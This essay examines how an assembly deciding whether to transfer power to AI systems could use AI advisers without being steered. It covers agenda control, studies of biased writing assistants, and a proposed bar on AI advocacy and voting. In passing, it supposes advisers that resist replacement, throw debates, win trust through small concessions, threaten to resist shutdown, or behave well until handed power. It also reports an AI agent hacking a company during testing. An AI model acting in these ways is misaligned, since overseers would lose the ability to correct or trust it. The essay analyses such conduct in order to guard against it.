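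A drafter whose proposal is rejected may be able to try again. *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) models this situation, with voters who have information the drafter lacks. After a rejection the status quo stays in place, everyone sees the voting record, and the drafter revises its beliefs and makes a new proposal. Secret ballots would limit what the drafter learned from a rejection, but they would also stop the public from seeing how members had voted.

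### Several issues at once

In a real transfer of authority, members would have to settle which fields to hand over, for how long, and who could end the arrangement. In 1976 Richard McKelvey proved that when a policy has several dimensions, as this one would, majority voting usually has no stable winner, and a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other.

In the invented example below, members from cities, farms and the coast score packages of terms out of 100.

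| Package | City | Farm | Coast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present arrangement | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Package 1 | 55 | 55 | 10 |
| Package 2 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| Package 3 | 10 | 5 | 20 |

Each package beats the one above it by two groups to one, because the drafter makes two groups slightly better off and the third worse off each time. After three votes, all three groups are much worse off than when they started. They would vote unanimously to return to the original package if the drafter offered it.

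*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a drafter who makes one proposal after another, fitting each to whatever policy the last vote left in place. The voters anticipate what she will do, and she cannot commit herself to future proposals. She still gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which nobody could do better by changing strategy alone, whatever policy was in place at the start. Economists used to think that voters with such foresight would keep a drafter in check by refusing the first step.

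The result requires a wide range of possible policies, as when voters divide up a benefit. It would not apply to the single scale from 0 to 10, because once the assembly had reached 4, a majority would reject every further change. All of these models also simplify how people vote, since real members have loyalties and can refuse to be rushed. But the most important condition is the drafter's monopoly on proposals, and the assembly can decide whether to grant one.

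### How suggestions change the people who write

Members could keep control over the options by writing the drafts themselves and using an AI system only to suggest wording. The suggestions might still change what members want to propose.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 American adults to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and the researchers had instructed it to favour one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue for the side it favoured.

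People's opinions changed too. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. Jakesch and colleagues found small shifts of 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. Still, if the effect carried over to the assembly, ten percentage points would be 30 votes. Only 10% of participants who already agreed with the assistant thought its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The experiment did not test warnings.

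*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a newer study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the study's first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. Those who used an autocomplete tool biased in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to the tool's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift occurred even among the about 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. Reading the AI's arguments as a list beforehand had a weaker effect.

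In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, votes for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side, while those of the control group did not. Warning some participants about the bias in advance did not reduce the shift, and neither did telling others immediately afterwards. One of the researchers, Mor Naaman, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the new opinions would have lasted until a vote months later.

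In *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues studied how the influence works. They interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions on the social media question. Many writers began by asking whether they agreed with the latest suggestion, instead of what they themselves thought. The critical assistant kept suggesting addiction and bullying, the favourable one suggested global connections, and the essays took up the same topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that it would appear in the essay by almost four, so a topic with a one-in-five chance of appearing would have about an even chance. The odds were still 1.65 times higher when Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people typed themselves.

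Rejecting suggestions did not fully protect writers. One participant disliked the favourable assistant's points so much that they wrote against them, but this meant they still wrote about the topics it had raised. Writers felt in control because they could turn down any suggestion, but they had no say over which suggestions they saw, which is a form of agenda control at the level of the sentence. The logs are not enough to prove cause and effect, because the assistant continued text that people had begun and may sometimes have followed their lead. But that would not explain why people with opposite assistants wrote about different things.

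Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies, so the studies are not independent replications, and the researchers deliberately biased the assistant in each one. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) used ordinary versions of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. In their main study, 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their views on political issues. A model then produced its own version from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph, and the writer edited that version until it reflected their opinion.

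Writers changed the AI's version only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own in 63% of cases. A separate group of 10,017 readers judged both, without knowing which paragraphs AI had helped to write. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI-assisted paragraphs made their writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. Most of the writers had said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. The study measured how opinions looked to readers, not whether the writers changed their minds, but this matters less for a drafter because members vote on the text.

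In a follow-up with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues also tested a warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position did not significantly help either. Training a separate system to pick less distorted versions reduced the distortion, but writers were then less willing to accept the text.

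The AI's version shifted readers' impressions by about 10 points when the model worked from bullet points and by about 5 when it rewrote a full paragraph, averaged across the 20 qualities they rated. A member who wants help with a motion should therefore write a complete version first and ask the AI to rewrite it, instead of giving it notes.

Suggestions also have benefits. In *PolicyPad* (2025), experts used an AI tool to draft policies for how language models should behave. One session started slowly but sped up considerably when the tool's suggestions gave the participants more ideas. One expert said the suggestions helped when it was difficult to put thoughts into words. A committee that has run out of ideas about how to end a limited transfer might benefit in the same way, though it would then be choosing among the AI's ideas.

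### Governments that drafted with AI

South Africa provides the clearest recent example of AI use in drafting AI policy. Its cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, and the government released it for public comment on 10 April 2026. News24 then reported that the draft cited nonexistent articles. According to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*, at least six of the 67 academic references were fake, as editors of the journals confirmed.

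In TimesLIVE's *Minister Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy* (2026), South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, says officials had most likely included AI-generated citations "without proper verification". He withdrew the whole draft and promised consequences for those responsible. The draft would have set up several new bodies to supervise AI, including a commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI, according to Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026).

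iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* lists several other official documents from 2025 with the same fault. A Trump administration report on children's health cited studies that did not exist, and some of its web links contained a marker associated with ChatGPT. The consultancy Deloitte admitted that AI tools had put false references in a report for the Australian government, and refunded part of its fee. German researchers found errors in 26 of the 492 footnotes in a threat report from the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

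Most of these documents were reports, not draft rules, and their known errors concern evidence. The errors do not show that AI steered a government from one policy to another. Fake references are also among the easiest errors to find, since anyone can look for the article. If the South African draft left out an option because an AI system never suggested it, no such check would reveal the omission. Malatsi's explanation covered the citations, but it is unclear from press accounts how much of the rest of the draft AI wrote, including the parts on who should regulate AI.

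South Africa was protected because its government published the draft, with its references, while it could still be withdrawn. An assembly that first saw the text of S on the morning of the vote would not have that protection. Canada has since dealt with the problem earlier in the process. iAfrica reports that after Deloitte's fake citations turned up in a health report for Newfoundland and Labrador, the Canadian government began requiring bidders for its contracts to disclose every intended use of AI.

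### Honest brokers and issue advocates

An assembly may also want an AI adviser to suggest options that nobody has thought of. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. calls this kind of adviser an honest broker in his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. An honest broker widens or clarifies a decision-maker's choices, while an issue advocate tries to narrow them towards one. If a visitor asks where to eat, an issue advocate recommends a restaurant, while an honest broker describes all the restaurants in town and lets the visitor choose.

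Pielke objects to stealth advocacy, in which experts claim to report only the science while pushing for a policy, but not to issue advocacy as such. He also thinks a group of experts with different views is usually better placed than any one expert to act as an honest broker, which is a problem for a single AI system that advises all 300 members.

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes a role for AI close to that of an honest broker. It drafts text for the documents in which AI companies set out how their systems should behave, and calls its conclusions very tentative. Under this text, an AI system would treat the decision as the user's, point out other options when the user sees only two, and ask whether the decision process suits the stakes. If it raised an ethical point the user had not asked about, it would say that this was a separate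 matter.

Its most relevant example is the head of an AI company whose safety team cannot rule out that the latest model is deceiving them. The team wants a pause, but two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and not pausing. In Forethought's ideal reply, the AI says that it cannot tell the chief executive the right answer, and adds four options to the choice between pausing and continuing:

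- publish the findings, with or without a pause
- ask the rival chief executives directly what they plan to do
- ask the government for outside input
- pause for 90 days, with conditions for resuming

The AI also warns that anyone in that position would tend to overrate their company's safety culture, and asks what evidence would make the chief executive stop. When Forethought gave the same question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, they mostly analysed the strategic situation in detail and advised on what to do. They rarely questioned how the executive was making the decision.

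Forethought's adviser does more than a pure honest broker would, though. Under the draft text, it should give a recommendation if the user asks for one and has supplied enough context. In another example, an executive has to divide computing power between teams. After some discussion, the AI says it leans towards giving more to the alignment team, which works on keeping AI systems' behaviour in line with human intentions, and discloses that wider social benefits are part of its reason. A restricted advisory role would let the AI list the options but not recommend one.

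Forethought suggests one test for whether to question a user's framing: would the user thank the AI for it, now or in hindsight? The test works for a career change but is weak for succession, because an adviser might persuade a member to want S and then earn the member's sincere thanks.

### Whether a longer list is neutral

Forethought's four extra options all involve more caution or more outside scrutiny than carrying on. They are sensible, but a system that gave more weight to speed could have listed others, such as merging with a rival or continuing with closer internal monitoring. Either list would widen the choice, but the two would tilt it in different directions.

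Pielke's honest broker can describe every restaurant because a town has a limited number. The possible versions of L are not limited in this way. If members could include or leave out each of ten fields, and choose among five lengths of term and four rules for ending the transfer, there would be 20,460 versions. Somebody has to pick the few that members will read. An adviser who ranked the versions from best to worst would still have to make a choice, because the ranking depends on how welfare is measured. The selection could also favour AI unintentionally, just as language models include AI in most of their lists of careers, fields of study and investments without being asked to.

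Adding good options can reverse a result. Suppose 160 members want delay (D), which keeps humans in charge, 140 want S, and the option with the most votes wins. D wins a straight choice by 20 votes. An adviser then points out that delay could mean waiting five years or waiting for an independent review. Both are reasonable, and the 160 split equally between them. S now wins with 140 votes to 80 for each form of delay.

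Refusing to add options would also influence the decision, because it would leave power with whoever framed the question first. An assembly that knew only of D and S might never consider a limited transfer. So the adviser should be able to propose options but not decide which of them reach the ballot. A rule requiring, say, 15 human sponsors for any proposal would leave that choice with members and apply equally to their own ideas.

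### Safeguards

Open amendment is the simplest safeguard, and it works completely in the take-it-or-leave-it case. If any member can move to replace 7.9 with 4, the median member and everyone who wants less will support the change, and no later amendment can beat 4. Members need enough time and a short enough text to do this. If an AI system delivers 900 pages two days before the vote, members can in practice only accept or reject the text, even though they have the right to amend it.

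Open amendment would not help the three blocs, because each amended version could lose to another and the result would depend on when debate closed. The assembly could avoid this by asking each member to rank all the options once and adopting S only if the rankings showed that it beat every other option one-on-one. In the three-bloc assembly S would fail whatever order the pairs were compared in, because it loses to L. It would also fail when delay came in two versions, because 160 members prefer either one to S. Requiring only a two-thirds majority would be less reliable, because 200 of the 300 members in the three-bloc example prefer S to D, exactly enough for S to win a final vote between the two.

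The pairwise rule favours caution, and an adviser trying to avoid replacement could exploit it by drafting one version of L attractive enough to beat S. This is less dangerous than the reverse, because members could reconsider S later.

Rival drafts by human teams would keep the AI from being the only source of options. The teams should finish before they see anything the AI has written, since even writers who reject its suggestions tend to write about its topics. They should also keep their drafts on the ballot after seeing the AI's, because the writers Röttger and colleagues studied had already written their own paragraphs when they chose the AI's version. Readers in the same study rated AI-assisted paragraphs 23 points more informative than human ones, so human drafts could lose just because they are less polished. One human editor could put all the drafts into the same short format, stating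 the fields, the term, who can end the transfer, and what happens if nobody acts.

If the adviser only watched, the assembly would lose the benefit of its knowledge. It could instead look for faults in every draft, including its own, and publish what it finds. It might notice, for example, that a clause lets the assembly take back the power grid in year eight, although the last engineers trained to run it by hand will retire in year six. To stop the adviser from searching harder for faults in drafts it disliked, the assembly could require it to answer the same questions about every draft, and have human engineers answer them too.

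## The bar on advocacy and voting

An AI adviser that points out a fault in a draft gives members a reason to reject it. If the assembly counted every such reason as advocacy, the adviser could say nothing useful, but if it counted only the words "vote for L", the adviser could still argue for L in other words. Members need a definition of advocacy that a clerk could apply to a transcript.

### What counts as advocacy

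A statement to the assembly is advocacy if it does at least one of the following:

- tells members which option to choose or reject, or ranks the options, on values that the members did not supply
- presses members towards an option by means other than information, such as flattery, threats or repetition

If a member asks "Which option gives people the best chance of running the power grid in ten years?", the adviser can answer "D" without advocating, because the member has chosen the value to judge the options by. If the member asks only "Which option is best?", the adviser would have to rely on its own values to answer.

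A recommendation is therefore advocacy even when a member asks for it. The request does not remove the adviser's conflict of interest, and one member cannot waive that conflict for the other 299. Similarly, American law lets the parties to a case keep a judge who merely appears biased, but not one who has a financial stake.

A warning describes a possible harm, its likelihood and the evidence for it, while a correction replaces a false statement with a true one. Both can change votes, but neither is advocacy because neither tells members what to do. An adviser could still use them to help one side, for example by mentioning every danger of delay but only the gravest dangers of succession. The assembly could prevent this by setting one threshold for all three options, such as a duty to report any irreversible harm with a chance of at least 1%. It could also require the adviser to correct false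 statements about the evidence, whoever made them. If the adviser then corrected 40 errors by opponents of succession and two by its supporters, a human team could check the same speeches for errors the adviser missed.

The definition does not cover an adviser that selects true facts for their effect on votes, because no clerk could recognise such selection from a single statement. The rules about who sets the questions and designs the tests have to address it instead.

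### Borderline statements

The table applies the definition to some statements that an adviser might make.

| Statement to the assembly | Advocacy? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You asked which option keeps the most engineers in training. That is D." | No | The member chose the measure. |
| "In your place, I would choose L." | Yes | It recommends an option, however politely. |
| "Clause 9 lets the AI systems extend their own term." | No | It is a warning that anyone can check against the text. |
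| "Only a reckless assembly would pass clause 9." | Yes | "Reckless" is a verdict on the choice. |
| "You should put off the vote until the port audit is finished." | Yes | Putting off the vote amounts to choosing D for now. |
| "The last speaker said no AI system had refused to hand back control. Two did." | No | It corrects an error. |
| "Eight of the ten experts you heard prefer delay." | Only if volunteered | A member may ask for the count, but an adviser that offers it is passing on a recommendation. |
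| "If you try to switch us off, we will resist." | Yes | It is a threat, although members need to know about it. |

The adviser can convey some of the points it is barred from arguing by giving members the relevant facts. For example, it could tell them when the port audit will finish and what it will measure, and leave them to decide whether to wait.

A threat from the adviser is the hardest case. It puts pressure on members to avoid a confrontation, but it is also the most important fact they could learn about the systems that might succeed them, so a rule that stopped the adviser from making it would leave them worse off. The assembly should let the adviser say anything, publish any breach, and then decide whether to keep using the system. The bar should set out how the assembly handles advocacy when it occurs, without keeping anything off the record.

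### What developers ask of their models

AI developers, including OpenAI with its Model Spec, already publish texts about how far their models should push their own views. In 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described one of the spec's aims as "avoiding steering users with an agenda", while still giving users critical feedback. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI also considered that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda".

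OpenAI published the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version reorganises the guidance around five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. Objectivity remains one of the firmer rules. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask a model to take a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the person wants to hear. An August update had also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, as OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record.

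The new passage closest to the assembly's problem appears in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. It warns that a model replaces human judgement with its own when it privately decides "what future society should choose". The model should instead raise relevant information and overlooked consequences, and leave the choice to the user. Mowshowitz sums up the policy as warning people that they are making a mistake and then letting them make it. The model should also support human attempts to correct it or shut it down, and flag any disagreement with decisions.

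These rules are looser than the assembly's bar would be, because a model would argue for S if any member asked it to. But OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, then those from the user. If the assembly's staff act as the adviser's developer, their ban on advocacy would outrank a member's request.

Whoever holds the developer role could also use it to make the adviser partisan, because explicit instructions can override the default of objectivity, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but these probably would not include an assembly's adviser. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also rules out using the models for manipulation or for eroding participation in civic processes, a principle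 Mowshowitz reports is unchanged. The assembly should therefore write the adviser's instructions itself and publish them. It would also have to test whether the adviser followed them, since CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI accepts its current models do not fully reflect the updated guidelines.

In *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly for its Claude models to read, Anthropic says it wants Claude to be even-handed in roughly the way a judge or civil servant is. By default, Claude gives balanced information on contested questions and does not volunteer opinions on divisive political issues. If a user asks for its opinion, Claude may decline to share it while admitting that it has one. This reticence does not apply to questions where the evidence is clear.

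Anthropic and OpenAI give different reasons for leaving decisions to people. OpenAI treats benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which its models should not pursue autonomously. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values of its own, but asks it not to undermine human oversight "even if Claude is confident in its reasoning", because training is still far from perfect and a model could have harmful values without anyone noticing. It limits this priority on oversight to the current period of development. On Anthropic's reasoning, the bar on advocacy could loosen once people can verify an AI system's values. On OpenAI's, it might not, because an adviser with excellent values could still take a decision out of people's hands.

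### Interviews with models

Anthropic also consults its models. Several Claude models contributed to the constitution, although people wrote most of it and decided what went in.

Late in 2025 Anthropic promised to interview each model before retiring it and record any preferences the model had about the development and use of future models. It did not promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its own retirement, but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had grown attached to a particular model.

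A model facing retirement has as direct a stake in the decision as any adviser could. Pre-retirement interviews let it state its preferences openly, at a known time, to people who keep full control of the decision, so it can advocate fully but has no vote. This is a useful precedent for the assembly, with two drawbacks. The interviewer is the company that trained the model and will profit from its replacement. And a model's calm about retirement may only show that its training included calm texts on the subject, so its answers are weak evidence of what it would do if it could prevent the decision.

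### Legitimacy and irreversibility

A decision on succession would bind billions of people who had no vote in the assembly. Thompson warns that people may not trust even sound decisions by interested parties. That warning would apply if the most persuasive adviser in the debate were likely to benefit from the decision, even if that adviser had no vote.

One objection is that interested parties lobby every parliament without making its laws illegitimate. But lobbyists face rivals of about the same ability, and few humans could match an AI system that can produce relevant evidence on any point in seconds. The assembly could openly appoint one AI system to argue for S and another to argue for D, and the bar on advisers need not exclude such open partisans. But a system that favoured S could accept the job of arguing for D and lose on purpose.

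A second reason for the bar is that members could not undo S if they adopted it on a bad recommendation. If the bar kept them from hearing a sound recommendation of S, they would lose some years of benefit but could still choose S later.

On its own, this argument supports only a ban on recommending S. But that ban would not keep the adviser's opinion secret. If the adviser could recommend D or L and declined to recommend either, people would conclude that it favoured S. The ban would also let an adviser that feared replacement press for D. It is simpler to bar recommendations of all three.

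### Voters that can be copied

Members can disregard advocacy that doesn't convince them, but an AI's vote would count regardless. Democracies give each person one vote, and nobody can quickly increase the number of adults, whereas anyone with enough computers can run another copy of an AI model in minutes. Suppose 100 of an assembly's 300 members support a proposal and 200 oppose it, and the assembly gives a vote to every running copy of a model that favours the proposal. With 101 copies, the proposal would pass by 201 votes to 200, so the result would depend on who could pay for the most computing power.

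Extra copies would also do little to make a vote more accurate. Suppose each voter has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly. If 101 voters make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the voters are copies of one model and all give the same answer, the majority will be right 60% of the time, the same as a single copy.

If the assembly gave each model one vote, a developer could gain 101 votes by releasing 101 slightly different models. It could instead give all AI systems together a fixed bloc of, say, 30 votes, in addition to the 300 human ones, so that copying would gain nothing. But if the AI systems voted together, S would need only 136 of the 300 human votes instead of 151, so it could pass against the wishes of most human members. A bloc small enough never to matter would be symbolic. A larger one would matter most when humans were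 almost evenly divided, which is when the public would be least willing to accept an AI casting vote.

### Whether a silenced adviser can warn

The most serious objection to the bar is that it might silence the adviser when members most need it. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, hopes that AI advisers could help humanity avoid an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems and humans lose control of the process. For this to work, he says, people must trust the advisers, the advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding the truth, and they must share enough of those methods for people and systems to trust one another's reasoning. If the danger is real, advisers like these would tell the people they serve to avoid it.

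He describes two ways this could work. In one, everyone has an adviser that explains what they stand to lose, and everyone knows that others are hearing the same thing, so a supermajority realises that it agrees and the race stops. In the other, governments receive equally good strategic advice, which makes them less likely to attack one another's AI systems out of fear or confusion.

A bar on advocacy would preserve most of the value of an AI's advice. An adviser could tell the assembly that a proposed system had a 30% chance of ending human control within five years, and give the evidence. Few members would then need the adviser to tell them not to build it. Goldhaber opposes designing advisers to advocate a set policy, because people would stop trusting them if their answers were written in advance.

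The bar would still have a drawback in an emergency, when members had no time to turn the adviser's probabilities into a decision. The assembly could give the adviser an alarm that halts proceedings for two days while human staff check its evidence. An adviser that wanted D could sound the alarm repeatedly, so members should be able to override it by a simple majority. The alarm would serve the same purpose as the adviser saying "stop," but would give it no say in what happened next.

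In Goldhaber's first scenario, public opinion would move quickly because everyone was hearing the same advice and knew it, but a shared error would spread in the same way. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he lists some ways the advisers could fail. Developers have a commercial reason to train away their models' concerns about AI development. Advisers might tell people what they want to hear. If different groups followed different advisers, some would slow down while others raced ahead. Cautious groups would then have less reason to hold back, because their restraint would no longer prevent an intelligence explosion.

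He quotes the researcher Wei Dai, who thinks that AI systems might come to see an intelligence explosion as too dangerous because they were not yet good enough at philosophy, strategy or alignment, and might then help humans arrange a pause. A reader of Goldhaber's essay raised the problem that current training makes AI systems best at subjects with plentiful feedback, such as coding and mathematics, while they lag in philosophy and long-term strategy. Improving their judgement in those areas might require the kind of general progress that the AI advisers were supposed to warn about.

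### Statements against interest

Some members might want to make an exception for advice that goes against the adviser's own interest. American courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but if the speaker is unavailable to testify, they may admit a statement that exposed him to so great a loss or risk of prosecution that a reasonable person would have made it only if he believed it was true. A similar exception would let an adviser that stood to gain from S recommend rejecting it.

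The exception would work only if members knew what the adviser wanted. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that S is dangerous, and that an adviser that favours S would warn against it 80% of the time if it is dangerous and 5% of the time if it is safe. A warning from that adviser would raise their estimate to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 94%. An adviser that feared replacement would warn against S whether or not it was dangerous, so its warning would leave their estimate at 50%.

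If members think the adviser is equally likely to be of either kind, they should expect a warning in 90% of the dangerous cases and 52.5% of the safe ones. A warning would then raise the chance that S is dangerous to only 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.525), or 63%. Manheim argues that models that help build their successors guarantee their own replacement, which makes the second kind of adviser plausible. An adviser could exploit the uncertainty by letting members think it wanted S, so that they would find its arguments against S more persuasive.

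A second trick is to win trust with a concession that does little harm to the adviser's case. An adviser could admit that AI systems had handled a port strike badly, then rely on its new reputation for candour when it forecast that L would be safe. It might also oppose a version of S that had no chance of passing, so that members would trust it when it recommended a version of L that put it in charge of AI research.

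In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court considered a statement that mixed an admission with a self-serving claim. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car. The driver admitted carrying it but said it belonged to Williamson, and later refused to testify at Williamson's trial. The Court held that the hearsay exception for statements against the speaker's own interest covered only the parts of the driver's account that incriminated the driver himself, because people often surround a falsehood with damaging truths to make it believable.

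Under the same rule, the assembly would accept the adviser's damaging admission without giving its other statements extra credit. But the adviser can already make such admissions, since they are facts, warnings or corrections. The exception is not worth having because it would add only recommendations, whose value depends entirely on whether members have correctly identified the adviser's interest. The adviser also differs from an absent witness because members can ask it about the basis for its warning.

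### An adviser that hides its view

The bar requires an adviser to withhold its recommendation, but it should never require the adviser to pretend that it has none. If an adviser has concluded that S would be a disaster and a member asks whether it has an opinion, answering "no" would be a lie. It can honestly answer "yes, but the rules stop me from giving it", and the member then knows to look out for a slant.

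How the assembly enforces the bar also affects the adviser's honesty. Anthropic believes that training a model to behave in one narrow way often changes how it behaves more generally. Its example is a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when people discuss their emotions, which might teach Claude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping the person. Similarly, training an adviser to seem neutral on succession might teach it to conceal its views on other subjects. A published rule of procedure, which the adviser can mention when it declines to answer, carries less of that risk.

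If members knew that an adviser had a view but not what it was, they would guess, sometimes wrongly. The assembly could adapt Anthropic's interviews to prevent this. Before the debate opened, a human office with no tie to any developer would ask each adviser what it would prefer and why, and would publish the answers beside the developer's declaration of interests. Human experts would then have weeks to reply, and the bar on advocacy and voting would apply from then on.

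This would weaken the bar by letting every adviser advocate once. It might also lead advisers to exaggerate, as the human advisers did in the coin-jar experiment when they expected their conflict of interest to be disclosed. The office could instead seal the answers until after the vote, but if S passed, members would learn the adviser's preference too late to use it. One early statement that everyone can read and answer seems less dangerous than a preference that members discover, or imagine, halfway through the debate.

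### The argument for handing over the decision

Bentham's Bulldog disagrees with the premise of all these precautions, since he thinks AI systems should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He argues that AI systems could surpass humans in three respects:

- In virtue, because evolution gave humans each of the virtues only to a limited degree, whereas developers can aim for as much as they like.
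- In judgement, because a world with superintelligent AI will raise hard problems, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition.
- In speed, because some threats may develop faster than any human can decide.

He also argues that advice would not be enough, because people adopt the moral corrections they resist least and so keep the errors they least want to correct. His example is the suffering of wild animals, which vastly outnumber humans and which most people never think about. He expects that people would ignore an AI adviser that called this suffering a moral emergency. He guesses that a future guided by a fair compromise among moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future, and that an unguided, human-run future would have less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best future's value.

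Bentham's Bulldog says that before the handover, AI systems should be free of scheming, good at philosophy and willing to revise their values. They should also have stable preferences, which he says current systems lack. He thinks they should prove themselves in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and receive more authority only as their abilities grow. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the systems are better at philosophy than the best humans.

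His conditions are demanding, but the evidence he would accept for them is weaker: consistently good behaviour in important situations where a system could have misbehaved. This is good evidence about a system that would seize power whenever it could, but poor evidence about a patient one that expects people to give it power legally, because that system has every reason to behave until they do. He also writes that AI systems are already nicer and friendlier than people. But in 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its autonomous agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and CNA cites the incident as a reason for closer scrutiny of AI systems' values.

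He compares a human veto over wise AI systems to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Unlike chess, ethics has no result that everyone accepts as showing who was right. He grants that moral answers may be harder to verify than answers in other fields, and leaves the problem to a later essay. He says that people who want to know whether a value the AI systems have settled on is objectively right should ask the systems, once they have some assurance that the systems are good at philosophy. His answer depends on that assurance, which philosophers are poorly placed to give because they disagree with one another.

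A veto can also be worth having when it is usually mistaken. Suppose that in 100 disputes the AI systems are right 95 times, and humans veto their decision every time. The veto blocks 95 good decisions and prevents five mistakes. It is worthwhile if each mistake would have been more than 19 times as bad as losing a good decision (95 / 5 = 19). Mistakes in everyday decisions are unlikely to be that bad, so his argument supports letting AI systems run ports without constant interference. But a mistake that nobody can reverse can easily be more than 19 times as bad.

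The argument from speed has the same limit. An AI system that has to stop a cyberattack in seconds needs authority over that attack, which a limited transfer can give it. People can take years to decide on succession, unless a rival forces them to decide sooner.

He replies to the worry about irreversibility that keeping power in human hands can be irreversible too, since humans have often locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. He does not see why human power that might pass to AI is less risky than AI power that might pass back to humans. The difference is who decides on the second step, because humans could take power back only if the AI systems let them. He would prefer an early handover to include a legal process for taking power back, something like a constitutional convention. Such a handover would be a version of L if it had a fixed term and a working way to end it.

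To prevent one company or government from using its own AI system to take power, he suggests requiring the leading models from several companies to agree on a plan, with human and AI investigators checking for collusion. This protects against loyalty to one developer, but not against a slant that competing developers' models share.

### Political rights for AI systems

Bentham's Bulldog accepts that if AI systems had political rights, digital minds would eventually make nearly all decisions. He sees this as an extension of the liberal tradition, which has repeatedly given rights to beings that society had ignored, and compares it to each generation gradually losing control to the next. He thinks excluding a huge majority of beings whose welfare matters would be a much greater disenfranchisement than letting them outvote humans. He adds that societies already deny children the vote, and that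 democratic participation may be valuable only because it produces good decisions.

The comparison with future generations ignores that parents cannot produce a million adult children in time to win the next election. His argument also depends on the digital minds having welfare, which is one of the questions the assembly would be trying to answer. Someone also has to decide whether to admit the new voters before they can vote. If AI systems voted on their own admission, the result would depend on how many copies somebody had made, so the existing electorate has to make that decision. He could accept this and still ask humans to extend the vote, and the bar on AI voting in the assembly would not prevent them from doing so.

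He offers a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Many people might accept, since few have plans that extend beyond the solar system. But humans would be relying on AI systems with far greater resources to keep a promise to respect the border for millions of years, so the compromise amounts to full succession.

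If there are no objective moral facts, he wants the AI systems to act like a parliament of the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would end up as totalists, totalism would get half the seats. In its new text, OpenAI rejects this reasoning for its own models. They may help a user reflect, but they should not treat a prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. The assembly's members could object on the same ground, because the AI systems would be voting on behalf of people who had not yet reflected.

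### Minimal goals and conservative means

On an intermediate view, humans may have to put AI systems in charge, perhaps because a rival is about to build something more dangerous, but those systems should pursue only minimal goals by conservative means. They would deal with the immediate danger and put off larger projects such as rapid industrial growth, the long reflection or settling space.

According to this argument, AI systems that behave well in familiar conditions might not do so in every situation or at every level of ability, so they should avoid drastic methods and rapid increases in their own intelligence. Larger projects require a deep understanding of human values, which the systems could not gain without the technology and intelligence this rules out, so they should leave those projects alone. To learn what people want, they would interview humans instead of simulating them.

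Systems like these might slow AI development down. If they cared about humans, the pace of progress would alarm them, and they might be better than human governments at negotiating a pause. They might also hand power back, but people would need to be able to use it. People who only read and approve an AI system's proposals gradually lose the skill of making plans themselves, even while their reviews still sound competent.

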